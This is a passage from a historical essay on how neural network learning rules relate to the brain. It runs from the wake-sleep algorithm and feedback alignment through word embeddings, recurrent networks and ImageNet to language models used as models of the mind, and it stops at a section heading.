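In five runs, the two modules' outputs had correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with each other but only 0.58 to 0.80 with depth. In one run, the outputs agreed mainly on the size of the shift, regardless of its direction, which scores equally well. For the rerun, the group simplified the images to one-dimensional strips, and it worked only after they supplied products of left-eye and right-eye dots as inputs. A plain network given the raw dots made no progress in 1,500 passes.

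Agreement can thus replace a teacher, though it does not determine exactly what the modules will represent. The method did not answer the other objections, because each module still adjusted its own hidden units by backpropagation. Training networks to agree about two views of the same thing later became a standard way to learn from unlabelled images.

### Learning while awake and asleep

In 1995 Hinton and his Toronto colleagues Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal proposed a learning method that needs neither a teacher nor backpropagation. Dayan had taken his doctorate in Edinburgh with David Willshaw, whose model of associative memory had impressed Hinton when he was a student. Their network is called a Helmholtz machine, after Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who thought the brain perceives by inferring the causes of its sensations.

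The network has several layers of units that fire at random, like those of a Boltzmann machine, but with separate connections in each direction. Recognition weights lead upward from the image to the hidden layers, and generative weights lead downward to produce images. Learning is difficult because a set of hidden causes can produce the same image in enormously many ways. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) avoided adding up all these possibilities by using a simpler quantity that never exceeds the true probability of the data. Raising this quantity pushes the network towards a good model.

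The wake-sleep algorithm trains each set of weights with the help of the other. In the wake phase, the recognition weights turn an image into a pattern in each hidden layer. Every generative weight then learns to reproduce the layer below from the layer above:

change in generative weight = ε × state of upper unit × (state of lower unit − p),

where p is the probability that the generative weights would have turned the lower unit on. In the sleep phase, the network runs from the top down and invents an image, which Hinton and his colleagues called a fantasy. Since the network produced the fantasy itself, it has the hidden causes, and the recognition weights learn to recover them:

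change in recognition weight = ε × state of lower unit × (state of upper unit − q),

where q is the probability that the recognition weights would have turned the upper unit on. Both are forms of the delta rule and use only information available at the connection. Unlike the Boltzmann machine, the network has no need of symmetric weights or of long periods of settling.

The main test used handwritten digits reduced to 8 by 8 grids of black or white pixels. The team trained a separate network for each digit on 700 examples, then classified each new image as the digit whose network gave the shortest description of it.

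| Method | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ten wake-sleep networks | 4.8 |
| Most similar training image | 6.7 |
| One network trained by backpropagation | 5.6 |

The comparison favoured backpropagation, if anything, because the team used the test images to choose its best settings. The ten networks also compressed the digits well, needing an average of 33.8 bits to describe a new image, compared with 59.0 for a code based only on how often each pixel was black.

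One weakness of the wake-sleep algorithm is that the sleep phase trains on fantasies, images generated by the model itself, which look nothing like real images early in learning. Another is that the recognition weights switch on the units in a layer independently. Suppose either of two causes would explain an image, but both together are unlikely. If the unit for each cause comes on half the time, exactly one of them is on in only half the cases. The wake phase reduces this problem because it favours models in which such conflicts are rare.

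The biological evidence was suggestive at best. Michael Hasselmo and James Bower had proposed that the chemical acetylcholine changes how strongly signals from the senses drive the cortex, which might switch the brain between the two phases. But people sleep only once a day, which had already been a problem for the Boltzmann machine.

### The Gatsby Unit and a learning signal in the brain

In 1998 Hinton moved to University College London to found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, set up by the British businessman David Sainsbury, funded it. Its researchers would develop mathematical theories of how networks of neurons perceive, learn and act, alongside machine learning methods. Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001, and Dayan, who had joined at the start, succeeded him as director. Two later members of the unit helped found DeepMind.

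Dayan had already helped identify a learning signal in real brains. After working with Sejnowski at the Salk Institute, he and Read Montague joined the physiologist Wolfram Schultz in 1997 to explain Schultz's recordings from monkeys. Neurons that release dopamine fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead. If the juice then did not come, their firing dropped when it was due. The neurons seemed to signal the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, much as Rescorla and Wagner's rule requires.

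The dopamine signal is still among the best evidence that the brain learns from errors, but it is weak support for backpropagation. Dopamine carries roughly the same signal to many cells, whereas backpropagation computes a separate error for every unit. A neuron that receives only the general signal has to learn by trial and error whether its own activity helped, which gets slower as the number of neurons grows.

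Also in 1997, a team at UC San Diego led by Mu-ming Poo reported that in cultured neurons, weakening the connection from one cell to the next also weakened the connections coming into the first cell. Poo told Newswise (1997) that "at least part" of backpropagation was a plausible mechanism for the brain. The change spread backward, as backpropagation requires, but it weakened all of the first cell's inputs in the same way, whereas backpropagation adjusts each input to reduce an error.

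### Changes in activity as errors

The 2014 slides revive the central idea of recirculation, that a change in a neuron's activity can carry its error. The network first learns, without a teacher, to reconstruct each layer from the one above. Then the activity of the output units moves gradually from the network's own answer towards the correct one. The change travels down through the reconstructing connections, and if the reconstructions are accurate, each unit's activity changes at a rate that represents its error. The learning rule is

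change in weight ∝ activity of sender × rate of change of the receiver's activity.

Hinton argued that neuroscientists had already seen this rule. Experiments had shown that many connections strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken when it fires just after. If the receiving neuron's firing rate is rising, more of its spikes follow a given spike from the sender than precede it, so the connection strengthens on balance, and if the rate is falling, the connection weakens.

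The plan still needed matching return weights. Hinton suggested that when many units carry similar information, existing connections can learn to compensate for missing ones. A slide on this problem includes the warning "this is where the woffle starts".

### Random return weights

Timothy Lillicrap, Daniel Cownden, Douglas Tweed and Colin Akerman found in 2016 that the return weights need not match the forward weights at all. Their method, feedback alignment, is backpropagation with errors sent back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden units had an error rate of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation.

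It works because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. Suppose the return weight to a hidden unit is positive. Whenever the output is too low, the unit's incoming weights change to make the unit more active for that input. If the output is still too low next time, the delta rule raises the weight from the unit, which is now more active, to the output. The forward weight therefore tends to take the same sign as the return weight, and the error signals then push the hidden unit in the right direction. Hinton and McClelland had seen a similar alignment in 1987, except that in recirculation the return weights adapted.

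The digits turned out to be too easy a test. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation. Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors, as LeCun's 1985 scheme had done. Many of the methods did well on the digits but fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Backpropagation chose the wrong category for 71% of the test images, feedback alignment for 93% and the best version of target propagation for 98%. These networks did not share weights between different parts of the image, because a brain has no evident way to keep copies of a weight identical. With shared weights, backpropagation got 64% wrong.

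The failure came from keeping the return weights fixed. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout, Lillicrap, Tweed and others trained these weights too, partly using a 1994 idea from John Kolen and Jordan Pollack. The forward and return weights between two units receive the same change at each step, and both then shrink slightly. If they start at 1 and −0.5 and shrink by 1% a step, the gap of 1.5 falls to about 0.01 after 500 steps, whatever changes they receive. Networks trained this way nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. Weight transport, the objection Grossberg had named, therefore no longer looks decisive. The harder questions are how the cortex could carry errors without disturbing its normal activity, and how it could learn from sequences.

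In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues offered an answer to the first of these questions. They proposed that feedback connections alter the activity of neurons, and that differences between activity patterns, rather than separate error signals, determine how each connection changes. This generalises recirculation. The shape of the cortex's main neurons suits the proposal, because signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body while much of the feedback arrives on distant branches, so a neuron might keep the two apart. The review made the idea respectable among neuroscientists, but it showed only that the cortex could learn this way.

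### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton abandoned the backward pass altogether in 2022. In his forward-forward algorithm, each layer learns by itself to tell real data from false data. The goodness of a layer is the sum of its units' squared activities, and training raises it for real data and lowers it for false data. The layer's estimate that the data are real is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(goodness − θ))),

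where θ is a threshold. If a layer has two units with activities of 2 and 1, its goodness is 5, and with a threshold of 3 it puts the probability at 88%. Before the next layer receives these activities, the network scales them to 0.89 and 0.45, a pattern with a goodness of exactly 1. Otherwise the next layer could copy the previous layer's verdict without learning anything new.

To teach a network to recognise digits, Hinton wrote a label into the corner of each image, using the right label for real data and a wrong one for false data. A network with four layers of 2,000 units had an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the training set. Backpropagation reached about the same accuracy in 20 passes. On small colour photographs, the new method was somewhat less accurate than backpropagation.

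Because no layer waits for errors from above, such a network could learn from a continuous stream of images. But it also needs false data, which Hinton hoped the brain might generate during sleep. In an early draft, he reported that the network could learn from a long stretch of real data and then a long stretch of its own false data with little loss. He later withdrew the result, saying he could not repeat it and suspected a bug. Alternating between long phases worked only with very small weight changes and very strong momentum, so the old objection to learning while awake and correcting during sleep still applies.

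### Recent tests in brains and machines

In 2023, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT first reported one of the most direct tests in a living brain. Mice had to rotate a pattern on a screen to a target angle by controlling two groups of four or five neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in the other turned it away. The team recorded the cell bodies and, separately, the distant branches that receive feedback. The branches carried error and reward signals, which had opposite signs in the two groups. Disrupting these signals with light impaired learning.

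A single broadcast message could not produce opposite signals in neighbouring neurons, so the opposite signals are good evidence that cortical cells receive their own teaching signals. They do not show how the brain computes those teaching signals. The neurons also controlled the screen directly, so they were like output units, and backpropagation matters most for hidden units several steps from the output.

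In a 2025 study, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama at UC San Diego followed individual connections between neurons while mice learned to press a lever. Connections close to the cell body strengthened when they were active at the same time as the neuron fired, roughly as Hebb had proposed. Connections on the distant branches strengthened when they were active at the same time as their neighbours, and preventing the neuron from firing made little difference. A single neuron therefore uses at least two learning rules, so a theory that gives every connection the same rule is probably too simple.

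Much of the recent work with computer models has focused on predictive coding. In these networks each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate units carry the difference between prediction and activity. The network adjusts its activity to reduce these differences before it changes any weights. Researchers had trouble training such networks with many layers, but in 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained some with 128 layers on simple image classification. Leading language models are still trained by backpropagation.

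Predictive coding may also forget less. Rafal Bogacz's group at Oxford gave the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If the bear fails to hear the water because of an injured ear, backpropagation corrects the mistake partly by weakening connections that both predictions share, so the bear also becomes less likely to expect the smell of salmon. A network that settles before changing its connections can adjust the connections to smell at the same time and keep that expectation. The group found that this kind of learning matched several results from experiments on people and animals better than backpropagation did.

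### Does backpropagation learn better than the brain?

Hinton's opinion has changed repeatedly. In the early 1980s he thought the Boltzmann machine was how the brain works. In the 2014 slides he argued that the brain does something close to backpropagation, and asked his audience whether they really believed that evolution could not have found an efficient way to make a feature more useful to the layers above. According to the blog post *What Neural Nets Really Are*, he told the news site Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again."

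By February 2022, in the conversation with AIhub, Hinton had come to think the brain could implement backpropagation but probably didn't use it. If a stem cell can turn into an eyeball or a tooth, he argued, cells can surely turn into something that runs the algorithm. His new reason for doubt was that backpropagation is too good at packing knowledge into few weights. A network with a few billion weights can translate moderately well between 50 languages. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about a billion connections, so a brain using backpropagation could fit the same knowledge into a piece of tissue the size of one point in a brain scan. He thought nobody would expect a brain to store knowledge so compactly.

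Brains have the opposite problem, with many connections and few experiences. Hinton estimated that a person uses about 10 trillion connections for vision and moves their eyes to a new point about 10 billion times in a lifetime, which leaves 1,000 connections for each glance. The brain should therefore learn as much as possible from each experience, even if that wastes connections.

In 2023, when he left Google, Hinton went further and concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He pointed out that the language model GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. The comparison is rough because it treats a biological connection as equivalent to one weight, and because the model was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read. The comparison supports the claim that backpropagation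 stores knowledge compactly, but not the claim that it learns more from the same experience.

McClelland emphasises this second point. He told Stanford HAI that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as a person to learn a language, and he blames backpropagation for part of the difference. Suppose a model predicts "sugar" as the last word of "John likes coffee with cream and honey". The correction may make "sugar" less likely in general, when the model should have learned only that John has unusual taste. The model then needs many more sentences about sugar to undo this.

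McClelland also says that "no one ever thought" backpropagation gave an accurate view of the brain. Hinton's slides show that this is too strong, but it is true of McClelland himself. His objection goes back to the letter model of 1981. In backpropagation, activity flows one way and errors flow back, whereas in the brain activity flows both ways and many regions influence one another at once. He is now studying recordings from animals and people to learn how the brain picks the right connections to change. Hinton has put half of his Nobel money into a prize in Sejnowski's name. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer that it is for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

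## From cognitive models to deep learning, 1986–2026

Engineers adopted backpropagation regardless of whether the brain uses it, along with several ideas that the San Diego group had developed to study the mind. Three of these ideas can be traced into deep learning: learned features for words, recurrent networks, and networks trained one layer at a time. Citations and researchers' careers show how much each owed to the joint work.

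### From family trees to next-word prediction

Hinton's family-tree network learned a short list of features for each person and combined them to predict a missing name. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, applied the same design to ordinary text. At the time, the standard way to predict the next word was to count how often each word had followed the previous two. These counts don't capture similarity between words, so seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" doesn't help the model predict a sentence about a dog running in a room.

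The Montreal group's network looks up a list of 30 to 100 numbers, or feature vector, for each of the preceding words. It joins these vectors into one long list x, which feeds a layer of hidden units, and the hidden units give every word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = b + U × tanh(d + H × x).

H and U are grids of weights, b and d are biases, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The network then turns the scores into probabilities:

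probability of a word = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all words).

If the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose the second word comes next in the text. As in the delta rule, each score should change in proportion to its target minus its probability, where the target is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for the others. This gives −0.67 for the first word, +0.76 for the second and −0.09 for the third. Backpropagation carries these errors through the hidden units to the feature vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts acquire similar vectors, and what the network learns about cats also applies to dogs.

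Bengio's group measured success by perplexity. A perplexity of 250 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 250 equally likely words. The table gives results for text not used to train the models, from a collection of about 1.2 million words of varied English.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Simple counts of sequences of up to three words | 336 |
| Best model based on counts | 312 |
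| Network without hidden units | 310 |
| Network with 50 hidden units | 268 |
| Network with 100 hidden units, averaged with the simple counts | 252 |

Learned word vectors alone barely beat the best counting model, and most of the gain came from the hidden units. Using four previous words instead of two helped the networks but hardly helped the counting models. On 14 million words of news, the margin was smaller, with a perplexity of 109 for the network against 117 for the best counting model. That network had about 12 million weights, and five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors.

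Bengio and colleagues describe their model as a large-scale application of an idea from the early days of connectionism, and cite Hinton's 1986 paper and one by Jeffrey Elman. Later readers sometimes start the story with Bengio and colleagues. In class notes from Columbia University, *A Neuro Probabilistic Language Model*, Winn (2016) calls theirs the paper that "began it all" for word embeddings, the usual name for such vectors. Hinton's page at the University of Toronto describes him as the first to learn word embeddings by backpropagation, which fits the citation. Mnih and Hinton returned to the problem in 2007 in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, predicting the feature vector of the next word from those of the words before it.

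In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google removed the hidden layer, which made training fast enough to learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Today's language models also begin by converting pieces of text into vectors, and most still compute their output probabilities with the formula above. Between these two steps, they have many layers in which the vectors of different words interact. As Hinton explained to Mitchell, these layers determine which meaning of an ambiguous word fits the context.

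Attention, the operation that lets the vectors interact, came from work on machine translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio in Montreal in 2014. A group at Google built the transformer around it in 2017. Nobody planned the whole development from the family trees to the transformer. Hinton admits to Mitchell that as late as 2012 neither the companies nor his own group really saw that neural networks would work for language, although "our very first impressive example was for language".

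### Jordan's and Elman's recurrent networks

Bengio's network could use only a fixed number of previous words. A way around this limit came from two members of the San Diego group who were trying to explain how people speak and understand speech.

Michael Jordan, Rumelhart's doctoral student, started from the fact that speakers prepare for one sound while still making another. In "freon", the soft palate can start to open for the N as early as the first vowel. In the French phrase "une sinistre structure", the lips can start to round six consonants before the vowel that requires it. But French speakers cannot always open the palate early, because French uses nasal vowels as separate sounds and doing so could turn one vowel into another.

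Jordan (1986), in *Attractor dynamics and parallelism in a connectionist sequential machine*, proposed a network with two groups of input units. The plan units hold a constant pattern that identifies the sequence to produce. The state units keep a fading record of what the network has already done:

state = μ × previous state + previous output.

If μ is 0.5, an output of 1 leaves a trace of 1 at the next step, then 0.5, then 0.25. Hidden units combine the plan and the state to produce the next output, and backpropagation trains the weights. The training specifies only the outputs that matter for each sound, and the other output units receive no correction. For an English vowel, it need not specify the position of the palate, which can drift towards the position for a following N. For a French vowel, it would specify a closed palate, and the overlap would disappear. Jordan's longer San Diego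 report, *Serial order*, applied the theory to speech in simulations.

Elman, a linguist in the group, fed back the hidden units' activity instead of the outputs. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes a cycle that repeats for every word.

1. The hidden units receive the current word together with the contents of a set of context units.
2. The network predicts the next word, and backpropagation corrects the weights.
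3. The context units take an exact copy of the hidden units' activity, ready for the next word.

The network learns what to remember because its hidden patterns must help with the current prediction and carry the information needed for later ones.

For the main experiment, Elman's program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined them into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that "cat" and "dog" were alike or that "smash" was a verb. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word, using six passes through the stream. Because exact prediction is impossible in such a stream, he compared the network's outputs with how often each word really followed. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the average match was 0.916.

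He then averaged the hidden patterns for each word and grouped the words with the most similar averages. Nouns separated from verbs, verbs divided by whether they took an object, and nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with people apart from animals and large animals apart from small ones. The network had found these categories from word order alone. Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging could create some of this grouping by itself, since words of the same kind follow similar words and the hidden units respond strongly to what came before. The match in predictions does not depend on the averaging, so it is safer evidence that the network learned something about word classes.

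Another network read 4,963 letters with no spaces between words. Its errors peaked at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so they gave a clue to where words begin. Elman stressed that the network was not a model of how children learn words, because children can also use meaning and the situation. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network of Elman's design on strings from a small artificial grammar, and it could learn to recognise them perfectly.

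Engineers borrowed the design. In 2010 Mikolov used what he called an Elman network to predict words for speech recognition, three years before his work on word vectors. But simple recurrent networks have trouble with long sequences. If an error signal halves at each step back through time, it shrinks to about a millionth of its size after 20 steps, so the network cannot learn that an early word matters for a late one. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber solved much of this problem in 1997 with long short-term memory, whose units can pass their contents unchanged from one step to the next. Google used networks of this type for speech recognition and translation in the mid-2010s.

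Transformers then replaced recurrent networks. A transformer compares each word directly with all the earlier ones, so it does not have to compress the past into one pattern, and it can train on all the words of a passage at once. The leading language models do not use Jordan's or Elman's feedback, but they learn from Elman's task of predicting the next word in a stream of text.

### Deep belief networks and the end of pre-training

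Hinton's other route to deep networks started from the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a single layer of hidden units. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) showed how to stack these machines.

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights, and record the hidden units' activity for every image.
3. Treat these activity patterns as data, and train a second machine on them.
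4. Repeat for as many layers as needed, then adjust all the weights together.

Rival causes of the same image depend on each other, which had weakened the wake-sleep algorithm. Hinton, Osindero and Teh imagined an infinite stack of layers above the hidden units, all with the same weights. These layers exactly cancel the dependence, so the network can infer the state of each hidden unit separately. A restricted Boltzmann machine is equivalent to this infinite stack. Training the next machine therefore replaces the upper part of the stack with a model that fits the data better.

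Their network for handwritten digits had three hidden layers and learned to generate both the images and their labels. It misclassified 1.25% of new digits, compared with about 1.5% for networks trained by backpropagation from random weights. Researchers soon found it more practical to train the layers this way first, a step called pre-training, and then adjust all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

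Pre-training helped because the slope of the S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25. An error signal that passes back through five layers therefore shrinks to a thousandth of its size or less, unless large weights make up for it, and the lowest layers hardly change from their random starting values. Pre-training gave these layers useful features before backpropagation began, and it needed no labels.

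Simpler remedies soon made pre-training unnecessary. A rectified linear unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so error signals pass through it without shrinking. Better choices of starting weights also kept signals from fading between layers. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton, working in Toronto, introduced rectified units to improve restricted Boltzmann machines, which were used in pre-training. A year later Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks of rectified units did as well without pre-training when they had plenty of labelled examples.

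In the University of Edinburgh interview, Hinton calls Boltzmann machines "a great idea that never worked that well". Language model developers do without them but keep the same order of training, first training on unlabelled text and then adjusting the model with a much smaller set of examples. The P in GPT stands for "pre-trained", which refers to the first step.

### Speech in 2009 and images in 2012

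From 2004 to 2013, according to the University of Toronto, Hinton directed the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had made him a fellow when he left Carnegie Mellon, paid for it. The programme brought neuroscientists, psychologists and physicists together with computer scientists, including Bengio and LeCun. It gave a small field regular meetings and support for students when most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. It is harder to find a specific discovery about the brain that reached the successful networks through the programme.

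The first practical success was in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used a pre-trained deep network as the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that identifies the speech sounds a short stretch of audio could contain. Hinton says in the University of Edinburgh interview that it was "only slightly better" than a technology that others had refined for many years. The improvement was enough for IBM, Microsoft and Google to switch. Google's version reached Android phones in 2012.

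Hinton tells Mitchell that speech came first because it is an easier problem than vision and because a project of the US military's research agency had already produced millions of training examples. In about 2006, Richard Szeliski, a former student of Hinton's at Carnegie Mellon, told him that graphics processors, made for video games, suited neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. They made programs run about 30 times faster. Hinton recommended them to about a thousand researchers at a 2009 conference, then asked the manufacturer, Nvidia, for a free one, but the company declined.

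Neural networks broke through with the public thanks to ImageNet, a collection of photographs assembled by Fei-Fei Li's group. LeCun saw that neural networks could win its annual competition, but could not persuade anyone in his laboratory to try. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever reached the same conclusion and recruited another of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky, who trained the network on two graphics processors in his bedroom. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that the right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Without extra training images from an older release of ImageNet, their error rate was 16.4%, which probably explains why Hinton tells Mitchell "fifteen or sixteen depending on how you count it".

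The ingredients of this network had very different origins.

| Ingredient | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Trains all the layers | Rumelhart's group in psychology, and several engineers and mathematicians before or alongside it |
| Convolution, the same weights across the image | Lets the network use in one place what it learned in another | Fukushima's network, based on recordings from the visual cortex of cats, and LeCun's later engineering |
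| Rectified linear units | Keep error signals from fading | Machine learning research, partly on Boltzmann machines |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Discourages the network from fitting chance patterns | Hinton's group; worth about one percentage point, in Hinton's estimate |
| 1.2 million labelled photographs | Training data | The web and paid online workers, with categories from WordNet, a dictionary begun by the psychologist George Miller |
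| Two graphics processors and fast code | Made training possible in about a week | The games industry and Krizhevsky's programming |

Psychology and neuroscience supplied part of the design, all of it available by about 1990. The main changes after that were more data and faster hardware. Jordan, by then a leading statistician, took this as a reason for modesty about deep learning. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he called it largely a rebranding of 1980s neural networks and objected to comparing it to the brain.

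Vision researchers changed their minds quickly. Hinton recalls that Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, two of the strongest sceptics, conceded he was right, and that Zisserman's group was building better networks within about a year.

### The people who carried the ideas

Some of the links are personal. Jordan, who had been Rumelhart's student, helped to train Bengio, the main author of the 2003 language model, when Bengio worked with him at MIT after his doctorate. LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before he built his digit-reading networks at Bell Laboratories. Sutskever worked on machine translation at Google and later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People began moving into the field early. In the tributes to Rumelhart that McClelland opened, Andreas Weigend recalls coming to Stanford from Germany in 1986 for a doctorate in physics, reading the chapter on backpropagation,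 and asking Rumelhart to supervise him instead.

The Gatsby Unit in London linked neuroscience to industry more directly. Demis Hassabis had earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he found that people with damage to the hippocampus have trouble imagining new experiences as well as remembering old ones. He then held a fellowship at the unit, where he met Shane Legg, a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

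DeepMind's game-playing network drew on this circle in several ways. Its lead author, Volodymyr Mnih, had been Hinton's doctoral student. The network learned by Q-learning, a method of estimating the future reward from each possible action. Christopher Watkins had developed the method in a thesis that drew on animal learning, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan proved that it reaches the right values under certain conditions. DeepMind deliberately borrowed from research on animals and brains, as with the network's replay of stored experiences, and Hassabis argued publicly that neuroscience is a good source of ideas for AI.

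DeepMind also bid for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up in 2012, but dropped out early. Google won with a bid of 44 million dollars after Hinton stopped the auction because he preferred to work there. Google bought DeepMind too, in 2014.

### Language models as models of the mind

Psychologists have since begun to use the resulting systems to study people. McClelland joined researchers at Google DeepMind to test whether language models reason better about familiar things, as people do. People struggle to say whether any C are A, given that some A are B and all B are C, but find the question easier when A stands for cows, B for Herefords and C for mammals. Stanford HAI reports that the models showed the same pattern in the group's 2024 paper. Like people, they also tended to accept a conclusion that is true or widely believed even when it does not follow from the premises.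 McClelland uses the result to argue that human thinking is less strictly logical than many psychologists assume, and closer to the intuitive knowledge that a network stores in its weights.

The models learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up the bias from it without thinking as people do. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) reviews this evidence and similar results on other reasoning tasks, and concludes that networks have caught up with people on many tasks using methods that differ from classical symbol processing. It is still an open question whether these methods resemble human ones.

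Millière's review also shows how easily a single test can mislead. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that the language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories in which a character holds a false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, and the model failed. Millière recommends the precautions psychologists take when testing children and animals, including using new materials, testing the same ability with several tasks, and comparing items that differ in only one respect.

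The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained a language model from Meta on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

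Critics doubted that this made it a theory of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers pointed out that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an order to choose a particular option, Centaur often still gave the answer that would have been right in the original experiment, so it had probably learned patterns in the answers. Binz and his colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool. They looked for choices that it predicted and a simpler model did not, and used them to improve the simpler model, which people can understand. The criticisms weaken the claim that Centaur captures human cognition more than they weaken this use. Rumelhart and McClelland faced a similar doubt about their adjustable letter model in 1982, and answered it by predicting something that rival theories did not.

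Philosophers have asked what the networks' success implies about learning in general. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that most of modern AI rests on supervised learning, in which a system makes a guess, compares it with a target and corrects itself. The target need not come from a teacher. In a language model it is the next word, and in a game-playing program it is computed from the results of play. If people learn in a similar way, Rothschild says, this would partly vindicate the associationists, who held that learning consists of gradual changes to associations in response to experience. The vindication would be only partial because the networks also depend on elaborate designs that no associationist imagined.

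Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, rejects the basis of the comparison. In a 2025 interview he said that supervised learning does not happen in nature, and added, "Squirrels don't go to school." Rothschild agrees that animals do not learn from labelled examples, but suggests that evolution may have found ways to turn an animal's problems into ones with a target, much as engineers did with text and games. The dopamine signal that Dayan and his colleagues explained in 1997 is one candidate, but it conveys only how much better or worse things went than expected, whereas a language model in training is given the correct word after every guess.

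## Rival explanations of the revival

Rothschild treats deep learning as a partial victory for an old idea in psychology. Other writers credit physicists, researchers who never left the field, or faster computers. They disagree partly because they are explaining different events. Neural networks became scientifically respectable again between about 1982 and 1988, but they became widely useful only after 2009.

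The revival began quickly. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT's business school estimated from the abstracts of 2,740 papers that the number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Olazaran, who interviewed Minsky, Rumelhart, Hopfield and others for his thesis, reports their estimate.

### Psychologists in search of a theory

In the mid-1970s Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow listed properties that a theory of the mind would need, including coping with missing or false information, finding a memory from a partial description, and letting several interpretations compete. Critics dismissed the list as hand-waving because nobody knew how to build such a system. In the last chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Norman wrote that the group's models had exactly these properties, and added, "Hurrah for our side." On this account,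 the symbolic approach had stopped making progress on everyday thinking, and the San Diego group won people over with models that did better.

Olazaran attributes much of the group's influence to an alliance between Hinton and Anderson, who had worked on networks in the 1970s, and Rumelhart and Norman, who came from the symbolic approach and knew its audience. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had read *Perceptrons* and Minsky's 1968 collection *Semantic Information Processing* at the same time and taught courses on both, but that his own work had followed the collection. The collection included Ross Quillian's work on semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled points joined by links, such as an "is a" link from "Clyde" to "elephant".

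In the 1981 book, Hinton argued that each point in a semantic network could be a pattern of activity over many units, and that each link stood for millions of interactions between them. Psychologists who already thought in terms of semantic networks could therefore move to neural ones without starting again. Feldman, who attended small yearly meetings with members of the group from 1981 to 1984, remembers them as "a small kind of revolutionary cell".

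The timing of the field's growth fits this account. *Parallel Distributed Processing* came out in 1986, and when Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990, they found that arrivals in the field first peaked in 1986 and 1987. *Reflections on connectionist modeling* (2023), a memoir by someone who was a graduate student at the time, credits the revival largely to the books. Before 1986, the literature was small enough that the memoirist took a course covering nearly every article ever written about networks of model neurons. A preprint of the books reached the memoirist's laboratory in 1985.

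The same survey contains the best evidence against this account. Only 5% of the researchers came from psychology and cognitive science, compared with 34% from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science, so few can have joined out of frustration with symbolic theories of the mind. The researchers may still have joined because of the books, whose opening chapters Olazaran believes introduced most newcomers to the field.

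### Hopfield and the physicists

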